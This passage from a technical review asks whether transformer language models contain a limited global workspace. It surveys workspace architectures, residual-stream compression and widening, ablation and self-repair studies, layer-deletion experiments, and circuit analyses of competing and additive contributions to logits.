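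When a digit moved to a new part of the screen after training, the full model identified it 93% of the time, compared with 6% and 8% for the two versions without attention for reading and writing. Processing inside the workspace had mixed results. It raised accuracy from 32% to 72% when the model had to recall a digit from two steps earlier despite a distractor, but lowered it from 91% to 74% on the simpler task of naming the current digit despite a distractor.

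In the most demanding task, the model had to remember an instruction and apply it to several digits. According to the paper's text, only the full model performed above chance, but in its results table the full model and the version without internal processing both score 56%. All the models had workspaces of the same size, so the experiments provide no evidence that limited capacity helped.

### Chaining operations through a workspace

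Workspace theorists also expect a shared store to help with tasks that take several steps. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tested this with a task that requires adding two numbers and giving the last digit of the sum. The network has an input module, a module that adds one and an output module, all connected to a workspace that holds ten numbers. At each step, a learned router uses a softmax to choose which module interacts with the workspace. To add three to a digit, the router should select the input module once, the increment module three times and then the output module.

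With hand-designed modules, the network answered every test problem correctly. A version that learned to read handwritten digits and increment them answered 90.0% correctly. The researchers also tested the hand-designed version on adding numbers it had not been trained to add. For example, they trained it to add any number from one to seven, then tested it on adding nine. It did better than a small transformer and a recurrent network in all but one of these tests.

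This comparison heavily favours the workspace model, because its designers gave it an operation that adds one, while the other networks had to learn addition from examples. A fairer control would give the same modules to a network without a workspace. The router also receives only the number to add, not the workspace's contents, so the design lacks the state-dependent selection that the theory requires.

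*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) reports that broadcasting made small agents fragile because it spread internal noise along with useful information. Phua gave the agents a workspace of four slots and trained them to imitate a programmed expert. Information entered the first empty slot without competing for it, so nothing in the design could keep noise out. Removing the whole workspace caused measures of access to information to collapse, but this is expected when the part that chooses actions reads from the slots, and it doesn't establish ignition.

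### Squeezing the residual stream

A bottleneck between layers can also reduce the data sent between computers during training. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model on computers connected by ordinary internet links, with each computer holding some of the layers and sending the residual stream to the next. They therefore compressed the stream after every transformer block except the last.

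Their model had 2 billion parameters, eight blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. A small encoder network reduced these to 32, and a decoder on the next computer expanded them again. The direct path that normally carries old contents forward unchanged kept only 32 coordinates. Each number took 16 bits, so 512 bits could cross between computers for each position, enough to specify about 33 tokens from the model's vocabulary.

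After 26 billion training tokens, the compressed model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.77, against 21.75 for the uncompressed one. A version with 40 numbers reached 21.60. This comparison favors the compressed models, because they were trained with a newer algorithm, Muon, while the uncompressed model was trained with AdamW. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon speeds up the training of uncompressed models too. In a shorter test where both kinds of model were trained with AdamW, the loss was 4.05 with compression and 3.86 without it, so perplexity was about 21% higher with compression.

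Even so, a 128-fold reduction did surprisingly little damage. Each block still worked at full width internally, and every position had its own 32 numbers, so the whole text never had to fit into one small store. The encoder also compressed contents together without selecting among them. The experiment therefore limited the capacity of every position without creating a limited workspace. It measured average prediction on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so a loss of detail that matters only occasionally would be hard to detect.

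### Widening the stream

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, went in the opposite direction and gave each position several parallel residual streams. If the rows of X are the streams, a layer F changes them as follows:

X(l+1) = A X(l) + b F(c X(l))

The weights c combine the streams into one input for the layer, the weights b distribute the layer's output among the streams, and the matrix A mixes the streams with one another. The extra streams let the model store more without much extra computation, because the layer's input stays as wide as before. With one stream and all weights equal to one, this is the ordinary residual stream.

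Repeated mixing can make training unstable. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that it amplified signals up to 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. They reduced this to about 1.6 times by requiring the entries in every row and column of A to be non-negative and sum to one. With four streams, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 57.6%. The largest gain was on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.8% to 51.0%. Training took 6.7% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the same method in a released model family.

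Extra streams seem to help because they come to hold different contents, not only because they add storage. If four streams start as copies, receive the same additions and never mix, they remain copies, and the model gains nothing. A model can make its streams differ in more than one way. When Xie and colleagues tested the components of the original method, learned mixing alone produced most of the improvement. *GHC* (2026) reports that models without any mixing between streams perform about as well as mHC if they still learn how to read from and write to the streams.

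These gains don't contradict the ResBM result. Xie and colleagues measured a 0.021 reduction in training loss, equivalent to about 2% lower perplexity. The ResBM comparison used different training algorithms, which could easily hide a difference of that size.

### Making layers compete

A fixed sum has another limitation besides its width. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the output of layer 3 is still present in the stream at layer 30, but the model can't read it separately from everything else. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer compares its own learned query with every earlier output, after rescaling those outputs to a similar size, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights.

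This method makes layer outputs compete, which the ordinary residual stream does not. In a fixed sum, adding one layer's output leaves the others in place, but here giving more weight to layer 3 takes weight from all the others. Each later layer sets its own weights, however, so an output that gets almost no weight at layer 20 can dominate at layer 21. The competition is therefore repeated at each later layer, with no common store for the outputs to enter.

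The competition can also become weak. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) tested a version in which layers attend to successive states of the whole stream. Neighbouring states share most of their contents, so they get similar scores, and the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-layer model. It stayed at about 0.6 when layers attended to the separate outputs of attention blocks and MLPs instead.

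Developers have begun to use the method in larger models, usually grouping layers to save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes groups of four transformer blocks each. But fixed addition still works well enough for released models. Raschka notes in *Attention Residuals* that the published version of Moonshot's Kimi Linear uses fixed addition.

### A memory of fixed size

State-space models process text with a fixed-size running state instead of a key-value cache. This state limits how much they can retain about earlier tokens and is the only route by which that information reaches later ones. The fixed-length vector in early translation models was a bottleneck in the same two ways.

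A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so a model can't use it to copy every possible text that contains more than b bits of information. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) combined this argument with a proof that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the model's size. In the paper's experiments, pretrained transformers were much better than state-space models at copying text and retrieving information from it, which agrees with the theory.

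Large models usually have enough bits to store their context, but retrieving one item without the others is difficult. The running states in Qwen3.6-27B have room for more than 100 times as many bits as a full context can contain. A simple linear-attention head stores a token by adding the product of its key and value to a matrix. If keys have 128 dimensions, at most 128 of them can be perpendicular to one another. With more tokens than that, looking up one value also retrieves parts of others. This interference increases gradually as tokens are added, without any competition between tokens for places.

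Many current models do not rely on the fixed state alone. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a design from Moonshot with three fixed-state layers for every layer of full attention, the same ratio as in Qwen3.6-27B. This reduces the computing resources needed to process long texts. The memory bottleneck affects most layers, but information can get around it through the full-attention layers.

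### Reasoning without choosing a token

When a transformer reasons in writing, the output of its upper layers can reach the lower layers only as sampled tokens. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this bottleneck by feeding the final vector at the last position back in as the next input, without first converting it into a token.

The change also removes the competition between tokens at sampling, because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen note that Coconut makes reasoning more efficient and lets a model backtrack or explore alternatives in parallel. They compare Coconut to their own workspace, which also holds intermediate results that never become text.

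But a wider channel did not help on every task. In Hao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, Coconut beat written reasoning on a logic puzzle that required searching many possible paths, but did worse on school maths problems. Committing to a token too early can rule out a path the model will need later. Arithmetic usually has only one correct intermediate result, so keeping alternatives open has less value. Writing the number down also gives later steps an exact value to work from.

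## Ablation and patching: how far processing is spread across layers, heads and positions

Researchers can also interfere with a trained model while it runs, without changing its design. If a transformer has a central site, ablating that site should damage many different tasks, and ablating any other part should do much less damage. Most experiments since 2022 have instead found that models keep working after losing almost any single head or layer, and many researchers conclude that processing has no central site. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the middle layers and less well for heads and positions, but the conclusion is wrong for some directions and individual weights.

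### A circuit with backup heads

The best-known case of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the heads that produce this answer in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using path patching. This method replaces a head's output with the output it gives for a sentence about three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route, such as the direct one from that head to the final scores. They first found the heads that affect the scores directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.

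The resulting circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the "name mover" heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one, which made it about 35 times as probable. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, 87% of this margin remained.

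Removing all three name movers, which normally carry out the last step, reduced the margin by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues called the eight of these heads with the largest effect "backup name movers".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 on their prompts. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so ablating one head at a time can underestimate both groups. The researchers then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after they removed the name movers. This ranking placed a backup above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking failed when they instead removed three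 other heads whose removal did similar damage, so these backups compensate for the name movers in particular.

Even the 26-head circuit, which includes the backup heads, is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For some sets, the circuit's margin differed from the full model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin, so the model must have other ways to find the name.

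### Why the total effect is smaller than the direct effect

The loss of a component often costs less than the component contributed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct token, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when researchers ablate the head and let all later components respond. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing responds, ablating it lowers the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is

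−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

so the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

A backup head that adds more after the ablation could account for this, but so could two explanations that involve no backup. In the first, a later component was cancelling part of the head's output. For example, if the head adds 0.5 to the score and an MLP neuron responds by subtracting 0.35, the net effect is 0.15. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.15, and the formula counts the other 0.35 as self-repair even though nothing has replaced the head. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that the model already predicts, can have this effect.

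The second explanation is layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10 and the scale ratio is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss.

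McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurements in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. Part of this came from later attention layers that contributed more, and part from MLPs that cancelled less. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads resulted from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

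Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it was so large that ablating a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. They estimated that normalisation alone could make up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found that a few MLP neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt, often did much of the remaining repair.

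*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tried to separate these sources in GPT-2 XL after ablating ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Of 0.97 points of repair, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and normalisation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is something the model was doing all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that support the correct answer, and moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite statement. If λ is 1 at the normal value and −1 at the opposite one, the contribution of a later component r to the answer closely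 followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of the 81 later components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope γ_r clearly different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, meaning they weakened the core's influence. In the intact model such a component can work against the right answer, and this effect shrinks as the core's signal fades, without anything having to switch on when the core fails.

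The straight line matters for the comparison with ignition because a reserve that switched on after a loss would produce a bend or a jump. The researchers saw neither within the normal range of activations, although they tested only one kind of question. They found the same pattern in seven heads of the indirect-object circuit. The backups still matter to the result. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, so the increase in those heads' contribution had helped maintain the answer.

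Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may respond to one shared signal. An earlier component would write into the residual stream that a name needs copying. The first capable head would copy it and mark the task as complete, and later heads would then stay inactive. They found some support for this: backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. This would be a modest form of broadcast, but they also list evidence against it as a general account. For example, heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups.

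### Heads with a general job

Some heads do the same job across many prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied how models pick up a task from examples. A prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" before asking for the opposite of "early". To find the heads involved, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is no longer clear. They then patch in the head's average output and measure how much of the correct answer's probability this restores (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025).

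A small number of heads produced most of this effect across a wide range of tasks. Together they carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding it to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, and the effect is strongest in the middle layers. A function vector has some of the broad influence that workspace theorists expect. The evidence for competition is weaker, since Todd and colleagues could sometimes add several function vectors together to trigger a more complex task.

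Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in the text. To find them, researchers hide a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes the usual score, which measures how often a head copies from that sentence while the model writes its answer. Heads that score above a threshold count as retrieval heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that models keep using the same retrieval heads after further training for longer texts or for chat. Some methods of compressing the key-value cache cause factual errors, which the paper attributes to the loss of these heads.

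Retrieval heads are probably less central than this suggests. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score used to identify them only detects literal copying, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. Heads identified this way in one domain also generalise poorly to others. Heads in trained models therefore do specialise, and a few matter far more than most for a particular task, but none of these studies found a head that all tasks depend on.

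### Deleting and rearranging layers

Early layer-deletion experiments used image networks that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated them on a transformer. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, but deleting any other single layer made almost no difference.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, and models with more layers were more robust. The exception was again the first layer, which Lad and colleagues regard as an extension of the embedding. Without it, later layers get an input unlike anything they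 saw in training. The first layer is indispensable because it prepares the input for the rest of the network, which does not make it a store that contents compete to enter. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a similar result in larger models, where removing one of the earliest of the 80 layers in Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity above 10,000.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made more drastic changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They left the first and last few layers in place and altered the ones in between:

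| Change to the middle layers | Damage |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Most |
| Skip them | ↓ |
| Run them in parallel and average the results | ↓ |
| Run them in reverse order | ↓ |
| Run them in random order, or in parallel several times over | Least |

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer hurt the model more than removing them, so the middle layers do different work from one another. The model still did better with these layers in the wrong order than without them, which suggests that they read and write in a common format. A workspace would need such a format so that many components could read its contents. But a common format doesn't limit how much the stream can hold or make its contents compete for space.

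The robustness depends on the task and on how the model is tested. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy fell fastest on maths problems and science questions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that deleting a single layer could cause sharp drops in maths and coding, while summaries stayed largely stable. Which layers caused the drops varied between model families. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that middle and deep layers can look unimportant when researchers only compare the probabilities of given answers, but are essential when the model has to write out an answer.

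How many layers a model can lose also depends on how researchers choose them. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B by how much accuracy fell without them. On a test of common sense, accuracy stayed above 75% after 22% of the layers, about seven of 32, were removed. Ranking layers by how little they changed the residual stream gave worse results. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests of whether layers are interchangeable, copying one layer's weights over another's and exchanging the two layers. The exchange test identified layers that were several times safer to remove on Qwen3-8B, but the two tests did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B. Calling a layer redundant is therefore informative only if researchers specify which change they tested.

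Some models may tolerate the deletion of a layer partly because the next layer would have undone some of its output anyway. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, even without ablation. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed in proportion. This can't fully explain the robustness, because GPT-2 also survives deletions well but doesn't show the effect.

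### What the upper half of the layers does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how far a layer's output reaches, which can't be inferred from whether the model's answer survives an ablation. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, they skipped one layer at all positions up to some point in a maths solution and recorded how much the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had clear effects, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. The upper layers still affected the prediction of the next token, and they hardly depended on one another. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the current prediction.

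This result limits where a workspace could be. Later positions make little use of what the upper half of the layers adds, so lower layers would have to write any workspace contents that guide those positions. Csordás and colleagues also infer that if the upper layers work independently, the residual stream must already hold everything they need at once, so its width may be an important bottleneck. In this report's terms, that would be a capacity limit rather than a limited workspace.

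They also found that neither the number of steps in a question nor the difficulty of a maths problem changed how deep the important computation went. They had expected harder problems to use more layers, as a chain of dependent steps would require. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for long written reasoning. Their measures are unstable, though. One put the useful depth of a small reasoning model at 75%, 7% and 89% of its layers on three tests.

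*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found some evidence that they do. On puzzles about family relationships, pretrained models used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relationships was longer. The effect was strongest in models trained on the puzzles without any attempt to preserve their general language ability. So transformers can learn to use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary training seems to produce only a weak form of this behavior.

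### Positions: tracing a fact and editing it

Interventions at single positions give a more localised picture. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle". They then patch in activations from a normal run, one at a time, and check whether "Seattle" becomes likely again.

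Restoring activations at the last token of the subject had a large effect in the early and middle layers, and much of that effect seemed to come from the MLPs there. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a model with only two layers, where the first MLP mattered more than the second. Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the restoration results, that the early and middle MLPs store facts about the subject. To test this, they changed MLP weights to make the model give a different answer. Edits aimed at the last subject token worked best, and in GPT-2 XL those made at the 18th of 48 layers generalised best to rephrased questions.

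Peter Hase and colleagues challenged this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). A successful edit at a traced location doesn't show that the edit had to be there, or that another location would have been worse. When they compared tracing results with editing success, the layers that tracing singled out were not reliably the best ones to edit. One simple explanation is that the residual stream is additive, so any layer before the answer is read out can write in a new fact that outweighs the old one, wherever the old one came from. Restoring an activation shows that the information passed through that place, but the weights that supplied it may be elsewhere. Damage after an ablation is similarly ambiguous, since the missing component could have stored the fact, passed it on or only kept the rest of the network working.

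Mor Geva and colleagues gave a more detailed account in 2023 by blocking attention between chosen positions and layers. Early MLPs first add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the question then reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads in later layers retrieve the matching fact. If this is right, the important position changes partway through the layers, so no single site holds the recalled fact throughout. An experiment by Csordás and colleagues with arithmetic problems fits this timing. Replacing the vector at one position after a given layer with an uninformative average changed the answer considerably in the first half of the network but very little in the second, by which point later positions apparently already contained the necessary information.

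Models can also collect information at positions whose own tokens mean little. In 2023, Curt Tigges and colleagues found that language models summarise the sentiment of a phrase at a following comma or full stop, and that later predictions depend on these summaries. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this happens because earlier tokens can't attend to the rest of a sentence, so the punctuation at its end is a convenient place to combine what came before. Their results fit this explanation, since the partial reversals between neighbouring layers were more frequent at line breaks than at most ordinary words.

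A comma like this can be an important local hub. But a long text has many such commas, and later positions can still attend to the original words through the key-value cache. In a given prompt, some positions therefore matter more for particular contents, but only the last position must carry all the information used to predict the next token.

### Neurons and weights that a model can't lose

Smaller interventions sometimes do far more damage than removing a layer. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) set to zero a few individual weights that an earlier study had identified. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only because they were large had no measurable effect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched for critical neurons in 21 models and found that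 masking as few as three of them could make a model collapse. In three models with 70 billion parameters, performance broke down on all seven benchmarks.

These weights and neurons pass a crude test for a central site, because nearly everything fails without them. A building's main fuse would also pass, even though it carries no information about the work going on inside. Like massive activations, super weights don't qualify as a workspace, because a weight is fixed after training and can't hold different contents at different times.

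Ahmad and colleagues came closer to testing for a workspace, because they changed the content of their core neurons instead of removing them. One neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of the other three models, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. Truth judgements in these models are therefore much less spread out than experiments with layers would suggest. The researchers measured the effect on only one kind of question, so it is unclear whether other tasks use the same neurons.

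Layer experiments are also poorly suited to finding a workspace made of directions, because deleting a layer removes only what that layer would have added and leaves the earlier contents of the residual stream in place. A model could lose almost any middle layer and still keep a small set of directions that many components read. Tests for such a set have to remove or replace the directions themselves, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the J-space in 2026.

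## Circuit studies of rivalry and addition

An ablation can show that a component matters without showing whether it reduces the influence of others. Two heads that favour different answers might suppress each other, or they might add opposite numbers to the same total. Circuit studies can distinguish these cases by tracing what each component contributes to a prediction. In most of the studies that describe their findings as competition, the rival answers coexist until the final softmax.

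### How contributions to a logit add up

Researchers call the scores that a model gives to vocabulary tokens logits. Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is a sum too. Let c_i be the output of component i at the last position, and let w_A and w_B be the unembedding vectors for tokens A and B. Then

logit(A) − logit(B) = Σ_i (w_A − w_B) · c_i / ρ

where ρ is the size of the whole vector, by which the final normalisation layer divides it.

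Suppose three components contribute +2, +1 and −0.5 to the logit difference between A and B. The total is 2.5, which makes A about 12 times as probable as B. The third component cancels part of the effect of the first two. A fourth component whose output is perpendicular to w_A − w_B would not directly affect the choice. Deleting the third contribution while holding everything else fixed raises the difference to 3, but the first two components still contribute +2 and +1. Components can therefore oppose each other in a sum without being rivals, since neither weakens the other.

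Normalisation links the contributions only weakly. If the fourth component doubled ρ, it would halve the difference from 2.5 to 1.25. The model would be less confident in A but would still give it the higher probability.

MLP neurons can make features compete. Suppose a neuron's activation is max(0, a − b), where a and b are the strengths of two features in the residual stream. If a is 3, the activation is 3 when b is 0, 1 when b is 2, and 0 when b is 3 or more. A second neuron that computes max(0, b − a) can be active only when the first is inactive, so a layer that reads these two neurons receives a signal only for the stronger feature. Both features remain in the residual stream, where other components can still read them.

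### Two groups of heads with opposite effects

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured how the contributions of different components add up in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers. Each prompt listed twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" after every complaint and "foo" after every pleasant remark, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. On average, the right label's log-probability was 0.68 higher than the wrong label's, making the right label about twice as probable. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66 to this margin, heads in the nine layers before them +0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. Removing the MLPs' contribution while holding everything else fixed would raise the margin to 0.79.

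Two groups of heads had larger opposing effects. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers attend to the labels of earlier sentences that belong to the same class as the new one, and copy those labels. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the logit of the label that appeared most recently. The researchers replaced the outputs of 20 readers or all 24 brakes with their averages and measured the change in the margin. They did the same in Llama-3.2-3B with heads they had identified there:

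| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Removing the brakes nearly tripled the margin in Qwen3-4B. It also biased the model towards whichever label came last, because the readers favour recent labels and the brakes normally offset this.

No single head in Qwen3-4B directly added more than 0.2 to the margin, so the answer had to come from many small contributions. Doubling the output of three readers raised the margin by 0.25 to 0.40, depending on the labels, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for three random heads. When Gao and Gao removed 17 other readers, amplifying these three made up for only part of the loss, so the readers are not just copies of one another.

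These results show opposition but don't establish rivalry. The brakes lower a label's logit, but the experiments don't indicate that they stop the readers from copying that label. The effects are also graded. The labels can fairly be said to compete over which ends up more probable, but the final softmax is enough to explain why one label's gain is the other's loss.

### Recalled facts against statements in the prompt

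The best-known study of rivalry between two kinds of information is *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). It tested GPT-2 small on prompts containing a false statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. The false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of 10,000 examples.

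The logits of both answers rose through the layers, from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, so the model didn't have to suppress one answer to strengthen the other. The false answer's logit became the higher of the two after about the fifth of the 12 layers, mainly because attention heads copied that answer.

Two heads accounted for about 70% of the total contribution towards the factual answer, "Apple". They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise that of "Apple". Ortu and colleagues had expected heads that favoured the fact to attend to the subject, "iPhone". Removing both heads reduced the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share from 4% to 50%. The researchers changed the attention weights after the softmax, so the extra attention to "Google" did not reduce attention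 to other tokens.

A reproduction by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B but found that it depended heavily on the prompt. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. Boosting the two heads then left only 175 false answers out of 4,329, but more than 1,300 prompts got an answer that was neither the fact nor the false statement. We would expect this if the heads only suppress "Google", since any other token can then become the top prediction.

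Dotsinski and colleagues found that heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised, and changing the most influential ones raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Even in GPT-2, boosting the two heads worked best on questions about cars and computers, where the product's name often includes the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the false answer still usually ranked above the factual one.

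The copied and recalled answers compete at the output, but the evidence that they compete earlier is weak, because suppressing the copied answer leaves the recalled answer's logit largely unchanged. A change in which answer ranks first also isn't evidence of an all-or-none process inside the network, since a small change in two logits can reverse their order.

### A head that suppresses what the model is about to copy

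The two heads that lowered "Google" do something similar on ordinary text. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues had already found that these heads lowered the logit of the correct name, and suggested that they helped the model hedge. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) then examined one of the heads in detail and identified three steps. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

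McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour this explains by removing the rest of its output. They kept only the output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

In copy suppression, one representation weakens another component's effect, as in rivalry, but the suppression targets the token that earlier layers already favor. The more strongly those layers predict "love", for example, the more the copy-suppression head suppresses "love". Other tokens gain only when the final softmax redistributes the probability. Copy suppression therefore reduces an early lead, whereas ignition would amplify it, and makes the model less overconfident.

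The head also has limited influence on the rest of the model, since most of its effect goes directly to the logits. Part of the remaining effect passes through the second suppressing head. Once the first head has lowered a token's logit, the second has less to suppress, so ablating the first head makes the second more active. This interaction is one source of the self-repair reported in ablation studies. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two heads account for 39% of self-repair when the name movers in the indirect-object circuit are ablated.

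### Facts as sums of partial answers

Recalling a fact without a false statement in the way can look like choosing one item from a store. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that Pythia-2.8B instead adds several incomplete answers. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they identified four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of associated words such as "Italy" and "Rome".
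- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both parts of the prompt.
- MLPs at the last position raise the logits of many countries.

"Italy" wins because both the subject and the relation support it. "Rome" and "Spain" each get support from only one of them, so neither has to be suppressed for "Italy" to win.

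Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by six. One component adds 1 to the logit for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a constant bias of 1.5 favours "no". The number 6 gets a total of +0.5, while 4 and 9 each get −0.5, so the sum solves a task that neither component can solve alone. The researchers use "additive" only for cases like this, where different components each support the right answer and the combination works better than any one of them. Two identical components that merely increase the model's confidence don't count.

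The subject heads often add irrelevant information. One raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt is about which country he is from. If facts had to compete for entry to a limited workspace, the question should help keep the sport out. Instead, the sum includes both the wrong answer and the right one. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this does little harm to the model's predictions, because the final softmax gives a low probability to any token whose logit is well below the highest.

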